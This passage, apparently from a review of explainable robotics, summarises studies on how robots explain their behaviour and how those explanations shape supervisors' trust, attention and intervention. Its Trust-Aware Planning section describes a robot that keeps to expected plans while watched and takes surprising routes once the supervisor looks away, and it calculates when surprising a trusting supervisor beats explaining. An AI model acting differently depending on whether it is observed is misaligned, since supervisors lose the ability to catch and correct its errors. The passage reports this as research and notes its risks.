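A robot that knew exactly what its supervisor believed would still have to decide how to explain itself. It might have one likely reason for its behaviour or several possible ones, and it could state each in a few words or in detail. It could also give the facts in different orders, or hold each back until it matters. Model reconciliation leaves most of these choices open, because its smallest complete explanation is only a set of facts.

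### Several short reasons

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) studied how much the assistant MIRIAM should tell the operators of underwater vehicles. Communication under water is unreliable, so the assistant often has to explain a vehicle's behaviour from incomplete data.

The assistant's explanations came from an expert, who watched videos of missions and said aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it did. The researchers turned this commentary into a tree, with general reasons near the top and details further down. When an operator asks a question, the assistant compares the tree with the mission so far and finds the reasons that could apply. It labels its confidence in each as high (above 80%), medium (40% to 80%) or low. This method works with any control software, including neural networks that nobody can read directly. But the reasons are an expert's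 interpretation, so they may differ from what the software computed.

If the vehicle starts spiralling up, it may need to fix its position by GPS, or it may be moving to a safe depth. The researchers compared three ways to answer an operator who asks why it is rising.

| Version | Example | "How the vehicles work" | "What they were doing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres | 5.05 | 5.57 |
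| One detailed reason | It is getting a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Several short reasons | It is getting a GPS fix, or moving to its safe depth | 5.57 | 6.14 |

The scores are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. They come from 21 people who worked on software for such vehicles, with seven people per version. They watched three videos of a mission alongside the assistant's answers. After each video, they rated how much the explanations had improved their understanding of how the vehicles work and what they were doing. The researchers did not test giving a single short reason because they thought it would omit too much.

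Several short reasons got the best ratings on both questions. The participants already knew a lot about the vehicles, so the extra detail probably gave them more to read without teaching them much. Beginners may need that detail. In a 2013 study of music recommendations, which Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used as their starting point, people without special training understood the system best when they got several detailed reasons.

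Giving only one reason worked worst, partly because the most likely reason changed during the second video as more data arrived. This made the assistant seem to change its mind when it had given only one reason. If it is 55% confident in one reason and 45% confident in another, giving only the more likely one will be wrong nearly half the time. Giving both also shows the operator what to check.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and the statistical tests seem to have treated each person's three ratings as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. The group that heard one reason at a time also rated their understanding of how the vehicles work higher with each video and had the highest score by the last one, so a supervisor with plenty of time might learn well from single reasons.

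### Explaining a failed mission

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) also measured objective understanding. They showed people videos of a simulated inspection robot failing to cross a gas station. Participants chose the cause of each failure from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read the robot's explanation and answered again. Each person saw one style of explanation for all five failures. The researchers analysed 238 sets of responses.

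| Content of the explanation | Example when the battery is low | Change in correct answers | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | It was going from A to B | Almost none | Almost none |
| Failed action | It could not follow its planned path | Slight fall, possibly chance | Almost none |
| Failed action and history | It set out, slowed to a stop and could not continue | Slight fall, possibly chance | Rise |
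| Failed action and cause | It could not reach B because it was low on power | Rise | Rise |
| Failed action, history and cause | It set out, then slowed to a stop because it was low on power | Rise | Rise |

Adding history helped only if the explanation also gave the context, meaning the circumstances that caused the failure. Without that context, history made people more confident but no more accurate. A supervisor who reads only that the robot "slowed to a stop" might feel sure that something is blocking its wheels and send a crew to clear the path when the robot needs charging.

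Unsurprisingly, people identified the fault better after the robot named it. The effect on confidence is more worrying, because a robot can list its recent actions even when it can't identify what went wrong. In that case, it should also say that it hasn't identified the cause.

The full explanation also produced the most trust. Trust was reliably higher than when the robot gave only its goal or its failed action, but not than when it gave the cause without the history. The participants were members of the public, and Robb and colleagues think expert operators might find the full version too long, as the 2018 results also suggest.

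### Success rates and failure cases

A track record shows how often a robot fails, which an explanation of one failure doesn't. Track records are especially useful with robots controlled by foundation models, which are large pretrained models that let a robot attempt almost any task a person describes. Users will inevitably ask these robots to do tasks that nobody has tested. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of information a robot could give before it tries a new task.

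| Information | Example for moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door | People who found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | It expects to succeed 1 time in 5 | 79% |
| Estimated failure | It may pick up the wrong object | 63% |
| Success rate on a similar task | It has succeeded 4 times in 5 | 84% |
| Failure on a similar task | It grasped a can but then stopped | 71% |

The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each participant saw 16 tasks from published tests of robot arms, with a different combination of information for each. They rated their confidence in the robot, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing, picked at random according to its real success rate. The "estimates" were also relabelled real results, so they were probably more accurate than a robot's own forecasts would be.

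Each kind of information made people feel better informed, and success rates made more difference than failure cases. High success rates also made people more comfortable letting the robot do the task. But only the estimated success rate improved their predictions, and only to 62% accuracy. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, so predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is a little unfair to participants, because the researchers inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure.

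People also seemed to expect too much from a good success rate. When they were most confident in the robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, so it would fail about one time in four.

A success rate can also mislead if it comes from only a few attempts. A robot that has succeeded 4 times in 5 could plausibly have a true success rate from about 30% to 99%. If it has succeeded 80 times in 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. The robot should therefore report the number of attempts along with the percentage.

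Failure cases didn't make people more comfortable, but they can help people prepare. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot putting away a vase. Someone who knows the robot might drop it can stand ready to catch it, but someone who knows only that the robot succeeds 80% of the time can't tell what to watch for. In a smaller study, 14 people saw a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. They too found all four kinds of information useful, and some wanted to know what a failure might damage. One worried about a can falling on a tile floor.

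Evidence from similar tasks has the advantage of being real, but 19 people in the online study said its value depended on how similar the tasks were. The researchers had three people match the tasks by the skills they required, because automatic methods gave less consistent results. A robot in use would have to judge the similarity itself. For example, an inspection robot's record in dry corridors may be a poor guide to how well it will do on wet grating, even if the task in both places is to drive to a valve.

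### Showing what the robot can do with each object

A success rate is an average over many attempts, so it won't tell a user whether the robot can lift a particular box. Wang, Kari and Abtahi (2026), in *Explainable OOHRI*, built a system called X-OOHRI that shows this on the objects themselves. The user wears an augmented-reality headset, which adds graphics to a view of the real room, and instructs the robot by moving life-size virtual copies of the objects. The system communicates in five ways:

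- A white circle marks objects that the robot can act on.
- A menu lists the possible actions for an object and greys out those that won't work at the moment.
- The virtual copy turns red if the user tries something the robot can't do.
- A tag gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach".
- An animation previews a way around the problem.

To produce this information, a model that interprets images and text lists each object's properties and possible actions, and extracts the robot's limits from technical data sheets. When the user tries to move an object, the system checks whether the robot can reach it, fit its gripper around it and lift it. If a check fails, the tag shows the problem. The user can then let the robot clear an obstacle, choose a different object or position, help the robot in person, or tell it to try anyway.

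X-OOHRI can correct a user's mistake without first estimating what they believe. Someone who drags a book to the top shelf evidently thinks the robot can put it there, and the tag corrects that belief. Users who never try the top shelf don't have to read about this limit.

Fourteen people aged 18 to 25 used the system to move a book, fill a bottle and vacuum a floor. All agreed at least slightly that it helped them understand what the robots could and couldn't do. Afterwards, nine recalled that the vacuum robot couldn't clean under objects, and seven recalled that it couldn't open a closed door. The study had no comparison group and used only virtual robots, so it can't show that the system works better than a written list of limits.

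Participants also talked about "the robot" as if there were only one, although a robot arm and a vacuum robot shared the work. The researchers think focusing on objects may hide the differences between robots, which could be a problem for a supervisor who assigns jobs to several of them.

The red colouring also divides actions only into possible and impossible. In a separate test, a real robot completed only 16 of 20 instructions to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. A tag could show the success rate for actions the robot can do but often gets wrong.

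### Choosing how much detail to give

Supervisors often have other work to do, so the attention they give to an explanation comes at a cost. But a longer explanation isn't necessarily more informative. The inspection robot's four surfaces, which cost it 1, 2, 9 and 10 points per metre, show why. Both of these explanations divide them into two groups:

| Groups | Detail, in bits | Average error in the cost per metre |
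|---|---|---|
| Concrete and gravel (about 1.5), grating and pipework (about 9.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Concrete and grating (about 5), gravel and pipework (about 6) | 1 | 4 |

Both take about the same effort to read, but the second is no more accurate than giving one average cost for all four surfaces.

Sanneman and colleagues used this contrast in their 2023 experiments to separate the amount of detail from its usefulness. In the navigation task, 45 people saw coloured maps that divided a 25-square grid into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others grouped them by an irrelevant property, such as their column. Participants then ranked parts of the grid by value, chose a route and rated their workload. Each person did this for two grids, one where the rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square and one where they were random.

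| Relationship | Correlation, steady rewards | Correlation, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the explanation and accuracy of the ranking | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Error in the explanation and quality of the route | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Amount of detail and workload | 0.23 (possibly chance) | 0.53 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that understanding always fell as the error increased, and 0 would mean no relationship. The link between detail and workload was the weakest of the three, but it was reliable when the researchers analysed both grids together and allowed for differences between people.

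The results suggest that a designer should remove irrelevant detail first, because it adds to the workload without helping anyone understand the robot. If the explanation is still too long, shortening it further will make it less accurate. Sanneman and colleagues suggest deciding how much workload is acceptable, finding how much detail that allows, and then choosing the explanation with the smallest error. This is harder when the supervisor's workload changes from minute to minute. The robot could give the two-group version during an emergency and all four costs on a quiet shift.

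### Putting the facts in order

People take in an explanation one fact at a time and may start drawing conclusions before they have heard all of it. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) gives an example in which Amy suggests a trip to an outlet store. Her friend Monica says that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and Amy gets more enthusiastic each time. Monica then says that the shops are closed for a holiday, so they can't go. If Monica had mentioned the holiday first, Amy could have switched to the park at once, and the other two facts would have been good news.

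The theory measures the listener's effort by how much their best plan changes with each new fact. One version adds up the changes in the plan's cost:

effort = |C₁ − C₀| + |C₂ − C₁| + … + |Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁|

C₀ is the cost of the listener's best plan before the explanation, and Cₙ is its cost after fact n. In the example, shopping has a cost of 5 for Amy, or 1 if she has both a car and good weather. Going to the park has a cost of 10, or 9 with both.

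| Order of the facts | Cost of Amy's best plan at each stage | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Car, weather, holiday | 5, 5, 1, 9 | 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 |
| Holiday, car, weather | 5, 10, 10, 9 | 5 + 0 + 1 = 6 |

The robot would choose the order with the lowest effort. Designers can square each change to penalise large jumps more heavily or, instead of comparing costs, count how many actions in the plan change.

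The same calculation works for Carla, who doesn't know about the pipework penalty and thinks the walkway is closed. If the robot tells her first that the walkway is open, the cost of her best route goes from 40 to 40 to 70, for an effort of 30. If it starts with the pipework, the cost goes from 40 to 90 to 70, for an effort of 70. The second order takes more effort because she briefly thinks the robot has to take a route with a cost of 90, before learning that there is a better one.

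The 2019 paper tested this idea only on a computer, but *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2020) tested it with people. The researchers first asked participants to guide someone out of a damaged building by explaining what had changed, one fact at a time. Their software then used inverse reinforcement learning to work out what order people preferred, and its choices matched 23 of 27 explanations it had not learned from. How much each fact changed the listener's plan strongly influenced the order, which suggests that people expect listeners to replan as they listen.

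The researchers repeated this with a map of a damaged nuclear plant. They then had new participants play the person trying to escape and gave them warnings about dangerous places in one of three orders.

| Order of the warnings | People who found the right route | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Order learned from people | 26 of 27 (96%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) | 52.5 |
| Nearest to the start first | 8 of 12 (67%) | 58.4 |

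People who got the learned order reported a reliably lower workload, but the evidence that they were more accurate is weaker. One of the 27 people in that group chose a wrong route, compared with about four at the random group's error rate, and chance could explain the difference. The researchers also used only 87 of 163 responses, leaving out anyone who failed a check question or took more than four minutes, so people who struggled with the task may be missing. Starting with the nearest danger had the worst results, although few people were in that group.

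### Explaining along the way

A robot can also spread an explanation over the whole task. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes software that finds the next action the person wouldn't expect. Just before the robot takes that action, the software gives the person the facts needed to make sense of it.

A later fact can make an earlier action look wrong, as it could with Fetch. One version of the software therefore tries to choose facts that keep all the robot's past actions looking sensible. Another checks only the next action, assuming that busy people don't look back. A more relaxed version accepts any equally good plan that starts the way the robot's does, so it can leave out more facts.

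Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover that collected samples and took photographs. The researchers had not told them that the rover had limited storage or that it had to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable while solving three spatial puzzles. Two of the actions were planted errors.

| When participants got the facts | Actions they questioned | Accuracy of their judgements |
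|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 7.3 | 80% |
| At random points in the task | 8.8 | 75% |
| When needed, keeping past actions sensible | 5.3 | 86% |
| When needed for the next action only | 5.3 | 85% |
| When needed, allowing any equally good plan | 4.9 | 87% |

People did better and reported a lower workload when they got each fact as it became relevant. Splitting up the explanation didn't help by itself, since people who got the pieces at random points did worse than those who got everything at the start. The version that kept past actions sensible also gave six facts, one more than the explanation at the start, so giving less information can't explain why it worked better.

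However, the study can't show whether the explanations made people overlook real faults. The researchers analysed only the 94 of 150 participants who caught both planted errors, which would have excluded anyone who had become too accepting of the rover's behaviour. For a supervisor, missing a fault could be much more serious than questioning a few harmless actions.

Explaining along the way also doesn't suit every job. A supervisor needs the reasons in advance if they have to approve the whole plan before the robot starts, or if they may lose contact with it.

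### Explaining only what surprises the user

Even a well-timed message interrupts the user, so the robot also has to decide which actions need explaining. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, propose that it explain only the actions likely to surprise the user. Their method is for robots whose software represents beliefs (what the robot takes to be true), desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to).

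They use the example of a user who asks a robot to put dirty cups in the dishwasher. The robot is near the cups, but it drives to the dishwasher first. The method handles this in four steps:

1. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that this user would expect to follow it.
2. If the next action in its plan isn't on the list, the robot marks it for explanation and adds it to the list.
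3. Before it carries out the action, it collects the beliefs that led it to adopt its current intention and any larger intention that this one serves.
4. It finds the next action that will change one of those beliefs, and mentions both.

Here the relevant belief is that the dishwasher is closed, and opening the door will change that belief. The robot can say, "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it."

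If the lists start out empty, the robot explains every new sequence of actions once. To avoid this, a designer can add obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and then going through it. Each user can also have their own lists. For example, the person who asked for a clean kitchen will expect the robot to go there, but someone else in the house may not.

The method builds on a survey of 33 people at universities and research institutions. Each person read at least three of six descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected, such as driving to the dishwasher without the cups. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 77%.

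Participants also rated six kinds of explanation for each situation. The examples below show what each kind might look like for the inspection robot's detour.

| Content | Example | Average usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The action | I am taking the walkway | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | I am going to inspect the platform | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances | The pipes in the corridor are hot, so I am going around them | 4.38 |
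| The key circumstances and an unnecessary action | The pipes in the corridor are hot, so I am going around them, and then I will return to the dock | 4.06 |
| Many current beliefs | The pipes are hot, the walkway is open, my battery is full and the valve is on the north side | 3.88 |
| Many current intentions | I will leave the dock, follow the walkway, stop at the valve and take a photograph | 3.34 |

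As in the failed-mission study, people got little from an explanation that only restated the action. They wanted the circumstances behind it, preferably without much else. But the survey measured which explanations people thought were useful, not whether they could then predict the robot better. The researchers have run the method only in simulation, so it is unknown how well it would predict a real user's surprise.

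Its picture of the user is very simple, because the lists record which action follows which but not why. Suppose the inspection robot turns away from the corridor on Monday because the pipes are hot, and explains this to Ana. On Tuesday it turns away because of scaffolding. Turning away is now on Ana's list, so the robot gives no explanation, and she will probably assume the pipes are hot again. Storing the reason along with the action would solve this.

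The method also adapts the timing of the robot's explanations, but not their content. The detour would surprise both Ana and Ben, so the robot would tell both of them about the hot pipes, but this would help only Ana. To help Ben, the robot would have to predict his surprise and also estimate which belief would cause it.

Surprise is also a poor guide when the robot is wrong. If its position estimate is 15 metres off, it may drive to the wrong valve along a route that looks normal to the supervisor, so none of its actions would trigger an explanation.

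## Do explanations lead supervisors to watch, trust and intervene better?

Explanations are meant to change what supervisors do as well as what they know. A supervisor has to decide how closely to watch the robot, whether to accept its decisions, and how to correct it when it is wrong. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. If Ana learns that the inspection robot avoids hot pipework, she may stop halting it when it detours around it. But she may also check her screen less often and fail to notice when the robot's position estimate is wrong.

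### Looking away from the robot

Most supervisors have other work to do, and their willingness to do it while the robot runs by itself is called neglect tolerance. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) tested whether an explanation increases neglect tolerance. At Carnegie Mellon University, 60 people played the video game Snake, which they couldn't pause, while a small robot called Cozmo drove across a map on the table beside them. They had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as a comet on a map of space. The researchers also told half of them that the robot's program was supposed to avoid those squares.

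Each person supervised three trips of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot entered a forbidden square early in one trip, late in another and not at all in the third. To estimate whether people were watching the robot, the researchers counted their key presses and the games they lost in the 20 seconds around each possible error, assuming that people play worse while watching it. They didn't track where people were looking.

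On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than the others. By the third map, the groups played about equally well. This suggests the explanation gave people early on what the others had to learn by watching. The evidence is fairly thin, though. The effect of the explanation changed reliably from map to map, but it was not reliable over the whole experiment, and the differences on individual maps could be due to chance. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so the effect may have changed because the maps differed, not because people grew more familiar with the robot.

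Whether a supervisor should look away depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose Ana loses 2 points on her own work each time she glances at the screen, and 200 each time she misses a fault. Glancing is worthwhile if the chance of catching a fault is above 1%. An explanation that lowers her estimate of that chance from 3% to 0.5% will lead her to stop. For each glance she skips, she then gains 1 point on average if the true chance is 0.5%, but loses 4 if it is still 3%.

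In the experiment, looking away did no measurable harm. People reported errors quickly and accurately, and the explanation didn't slow them down. But they were watching for one obvious kind of error, on a table next to them, for a minute at a time. Noticing a rare fault after several quiet hours is much harder for a supervisor. The explanation was also more reassuring than the robot's performance justified, since the robot entered a forbidden square in two of every three trips.

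*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a 2013 experiment with RoboLeader, software that manages a team of robots for a human operator. When RoboLeader was highly autonomous, operators tended to become complacent and accept what it did without checking.

### Earning trust before taking surprising routes

People watch a robot less as they come to trust it, and a robot can take this into account when it plans. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), the robot starts with explicable plans, which already look sensible to the supervisor. Once the supervisor trusts it enough to look away, it switches to more efficient plans that would have surprised them earlier.

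The method divides trust into levels. At level i, the supervisor watches a task with probability ω(i), which falls as trust rises. An explicable plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. If the robot chooses an unexpected plan, there are three possible results:

| What happens | Probability | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor doesn't watch and sees only that the robot finished | 1 − ω(i) | Up one level |
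| The supervisor watches and accepts the plan | ω(i) × P | No change |
| The supervisor watches and doesn't accept it | ω(i) × (1 − P) | Down one level |

P is higher for plans that are closer to what the supervisor expects. The expected cost of the unexpected plan is

(1 − ω(i)) × C + ω(i) × C_watched.

C is the cost of completing the plan. C_watched is the cost when the supervisor is watching, which includes the work done before they stop the robot and a penalty for not reaching the goal.

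Suppose Ana expects the inspection robot to use the corridor and always stops it if she sees it on the walkway. The robot loses 90 points for taking the corridor and 70 for taking the walkway. If she stops it, it loses 20 points for the wasted travel and 100 for the missing photograph. The table uses the rates of watching that Zahedi and colleagues estimated from their experiment.

| Ana's trust | Chance that she watches | Expected cost of the walkway | Cost of the corridor | Better choice |
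|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 72% | 106 | 90 | Corridor |
| Low | 64% | 102 | 90 | Corridor |
| High | 52% | 96 | 90 | Corridor |
| Highest | 23% | 82 | 90 | Walkway |

The robot also has to consider later tasks, because Ana will trust it less if she catches it on the walkway. In this example, considering them doesn't change any of its choices.

The robot could also tell Ana about the pipework, since the theory counts a plan as explicable if an explanation makes it look best. Even if explaining adds 5 points, the walkway has a total cost of 75 and is the best option at every level of trust. Surprising a trusting supervisor instead of explaining would make sense only if the explanation added more than about 12 points.

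In the experiment, which did not include explanations, participants supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds using a map that differed from the robot's. In each round, they could watch the robot or label images for 100 points. They also earned 100 points if the robot reached its goal, lost 200 if it failed, and earned 50 if they stopped it while it was doing something wrong. After every round, they answered four questions about trust, and their answers determined the robot's next task.

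The researchers assigned 79 people to four groups. In one group, the robot used the trust-aware policy. It followed the plans people expected at the two lower levels of trust and its own most efficient plans at the two higher levels. In the other three groups, the robot always did what people expected, always took its most efficient plan, or chose between the two at random. By the last round, trust averaged 0.74 out of 1 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.39 for the one that always took its most efficient plan. Trust grew fastest in the robot that always did what people expected, but not reliably faster than in the trust-aware robot.

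The trust-aware robot also had a far lower average total cost than the robot that always followed the expected plan (156 against 3,170), counting both the robot's plans and the time people spent watching. Much of this gap comes from a single task, which the robot got only at the highest level of trust. In that task, the expected route cost 500 and the lowest-cost route cost 19. In the other three tasks, the expected route cost at most about twice as much as the lowest-cost one. The analysis also left out anyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, so it provides little evidence about people who stop watching almost at once.

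Every plan worked on the robot's own map, so people who trusted the robot were always right to do so. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model is correct, but acknowledge that it may not be. If the inspection robot's position estimate is wrong, this policy could send it down an unfamiliar route just when Ana has stopped watching. They suggest adding a small chance of failure to the robot's calculations, with a large penalty for failing while nobody is watching, so that the robot avoids building more trust than it deserves.

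A robot that has lost someone's trust may be able to regain it by explaining itself. In *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help immediately when asked. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot gave a reason. Measuring trust only once, just after the refusal, would not have shown this benefit.

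### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) calls it misuse when a supervisor accepts bad advice and disuse when they reject good advice. An explanation that makes people follow a robot more often will reduce disuse, but it may increase misuse. To calibrate someone's trust, an explanation has to help them tell good advice from bad.

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) tested this in a simulated military scouting mission. A robot scanned each of eight buildings and reported whether it was safe, then the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took time to put on and take off, but a participant who met danger without it was killed in the simulation and had to search the whole town again.

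One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed armed gunmen, so it was wrong about one time in six. Each version gave one of three kinds of report:

- **No explanation:** only the verdict that the building was safe or dangerous.
- **Confidence:** the verdict and how sure the robot was, such as 78%.
- **Sensor readings:** the verdict and what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had each picked up.

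The researchers analysed data from 140 people, who each did three missions with one version of the robot. The table shows the averages for the robot with the faulty camera.

| Measure | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the robot's advice | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Made the correct choice | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Completed the mission | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
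| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

Both explanations reliably improved every measure except how often people followed the recommendations. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right about 83% of the time. People without explanations were right less often than that, so they must have rejected some correct recommendations. People with explanations were right more often, so they must have rejected some wrong ones.

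The averages allow a rough estimate of how well people separated good advice from bad. Following good advice adds equally to the first two rows of the table, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If b is the share of bad advice that people followed, and one recommendation in six was bad, then

share followed − share correct = (2b − 1) / 6.

| Estimate | No explanation | Confidence | Sensor readings |
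|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice that people followed | 78% | 96% | 91% |
| Bad advice that people followed | 57% | 28% | 34% |

On these figures, explanations reduced both disuse and misuse because they contained clues about when the robot was wrong. When the camera missed a gunman, readings from the other sensors sometimes conflicted with the camera's, which lowered the robot's confidence. A participant could learn to put on the gear whenever confidence was low, or whenever the camera detected nothing but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation.

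Explanations made no reliable difference when the robot was always right. People made the correct choice 93% of the time without an explanation, and they had no bad advice to reject.

People also trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one once it explained itself, which looks like poor calibration. Wang and colleagues argue that the explanations made the faulty robot more useful, so some of the extra trust was warranted. People's choices support this, because they didn't accept everything the robot reported. But the sensor readings would be more useful than the percentages after the mission, because only the readings would let someone work out that the camera needed repair.

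### Supervising several vehicles

Researchers have also studied software that recommends plans to a person in charge of several unmanned vehicles. Many use a model based on the three levels of situation awareness. The software can show its current plan (level 1), the reasons for the plan (level 2), and the predicted outcome with its uncertainty (level 3). The researchers call this information "transparency".

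*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which software suggested a main plan and a backup for each mission. Participants did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The main plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As transparency increased, people performed better and trusted the software more, and their workload and response times did not increase. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, reports the same pattern across a series of these experiments, with people more likely to accept correct plans and reject incorrect ones when transparency was higher.

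Reasons are especially useful when the operator has information the software lacks. Suppose the software recommends a slow vehicle to save fuel, but the operator has just heard that a tanker is on its way. The operator can't tell from the recommendation alone that it is based on an outdated concern, but if the screen also shows the reason, they can reject the plan at once.

It is less clear how much information to show. The 2018 paper that discusses RoboLeader also describes an experiment in which people watched for threats in a simulated environment while monitoring a robot carrying supplies. They understood and predicted the robot best when its display showed its plans, reasons and expected results. Adding its uncertainty didn't help further. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, compared several similar experiments and found conflicting results. In one, trust increased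 only when the software showed its uncertainty. In another, showing its reasons increased trust but showing its uncertainty didn't. People in Mercado and colleagues' experiment found the display easier to use with the extra information, while those in a similar experiment found it harder to use when it showed uncertainty.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) summarizes later research and reports that transparency usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, in most studies without slowing them down. But some studies found no benefit, and in others people became less accurate because they agreed with the software too readily.

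Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an operator gets 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions | Bad advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 | 10 |
| With reasons | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 82 | 14 |

Here the operator makes more correct decisions overall but also accepts four more bad plans. If a bad plan could destroy a vehicle and rejecting a good one only wastes a few minutes, the reasons have done more harm than good. Studies therefore need to report accepted bad plans and rejected good plans separately.

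Confidence figures have also given mixed results. They worked well for the scouting robot, but *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found that greater transparency helped people choose the best unmanned vehicle for a mission and confidence figures did not. This is possibly because everyone in the 2024 experiment had at least some information about the software's reasoning. The scouting experiment compared a robot that gave its confidence with one that gave only a verdict, so the percentage was the only clue people had beyond the verdict itself.

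### Supervising a firefighting robot

Four bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested different ways of explaining the same simulated firefighting robot, Brutus. Ruben Verhagen, who led the earlier Delft experiment with RescueBot, was a supervisor for all four. Because these are student projects with small samples, they are weaker evidence than the published experiments.

Brutus searches 14 offices in a burning building and sometimes faces a moral decision, such as whether to send in a firefighter to rescue a victim. It uses conditions such as the temperature, the spread of the smoke and the number of victims to calculate how sensitive the decision is. Brutus decides for itself if the result is below a threshold and asks the supervisor if it is above. The supervisor can take over any decision or hand one back, and the students measured disagreement by how often this happened.

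Three theses from 2024 tested alternatives to the standard explanation, a chart of how much each condition contributed to the result. Each had 40 participants, half of whom saw the standard explanation, and none found a significant difference between the groups. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024) compared the chart with general rules about when decisions tend to be sensitive. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024) let the other half open the chart only when they wanted it. *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time* (Ibanez, 2024) made the other half's explanations less detailed as the task went on.

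*Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024) compared the chart with the same information in words and concluded that text can improve supervision and trust.

| Measure | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| Moral trust (out of 7) | 5.05 | 5.73 |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 5) | 3.89 | 4.08 |
| Times the supervisor changed who would decide | 0.80 | 1.10 |

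Pietroianu didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. Only the difference in trust in the robot's ability would be statistically significant in a standard test on the reported averages (p of about 0.02). The text may not have caused even that difference, because its readers were better educated and more inclined to trust technology before the experiment.

The theses are also not four independent tests. The chart group took part first, and Pietroianu notes that other studies were going to use the same data. Pandeva's chart group matches Pietroianu's almost exactly in age, gender and gaming experience, so the two theses probably share a comparison group. If those 20 people were unusually trusting, that would have affected every comparison with them.

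The form of an explanation may still matter despite the lack of differences, because with 20 people per group, these experiments, like Kap's, were likely to detect only large ones. Some of the alternatives were also weak. In one of Pandeva's examples, Brutus hands over a decision because it is too sensitive, then adds that decisions in similar conditions are this sensitive in only 31% of cases. This makes the decision sound like an exception without explaining why it is one.

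Most importantly, Brutus was a capable robot that seldom gave people a reason to object. At least half the people in each of Pietroianu's groups never changed who would decide. Similarly, in the scouting experiment, explanations made no reliable difference to people whose robot was always right. The number of changes is also hard to interpret, because the theses contain no record of whether each one led to a better decision. Pietroianu sees the higher number in the text group as a sign of healthy scepticism, but it could equally mean that people took over decisions they should have left to the robot. A better test would include some clearly bad decisions by the robot and count how many of them people caught.

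### Correcting what the robot has learned

A supervisor who rejects a robot's decision may still not know how to improve the next one. *Robots That Know What to Ask* studies this problem with a robot arm that learns its priorities from people who guide it by hand. These people have more direct control than a supervisor usually has, but they must also work out what the robot has misunderstood.

Suppose someone teaches the arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. They keep the mug upright every time, but it passes 12, 45 and 30 centimetres from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were just concentrating on the mug. Its software treats the large variation as a sign that they may not have been paying attention to the distance. If variation this large turns up in 5% of cases when people pay attention and 60% when they don't, and both were equally likely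 to begin with, the chance that the person wasn't paying attention is

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%.

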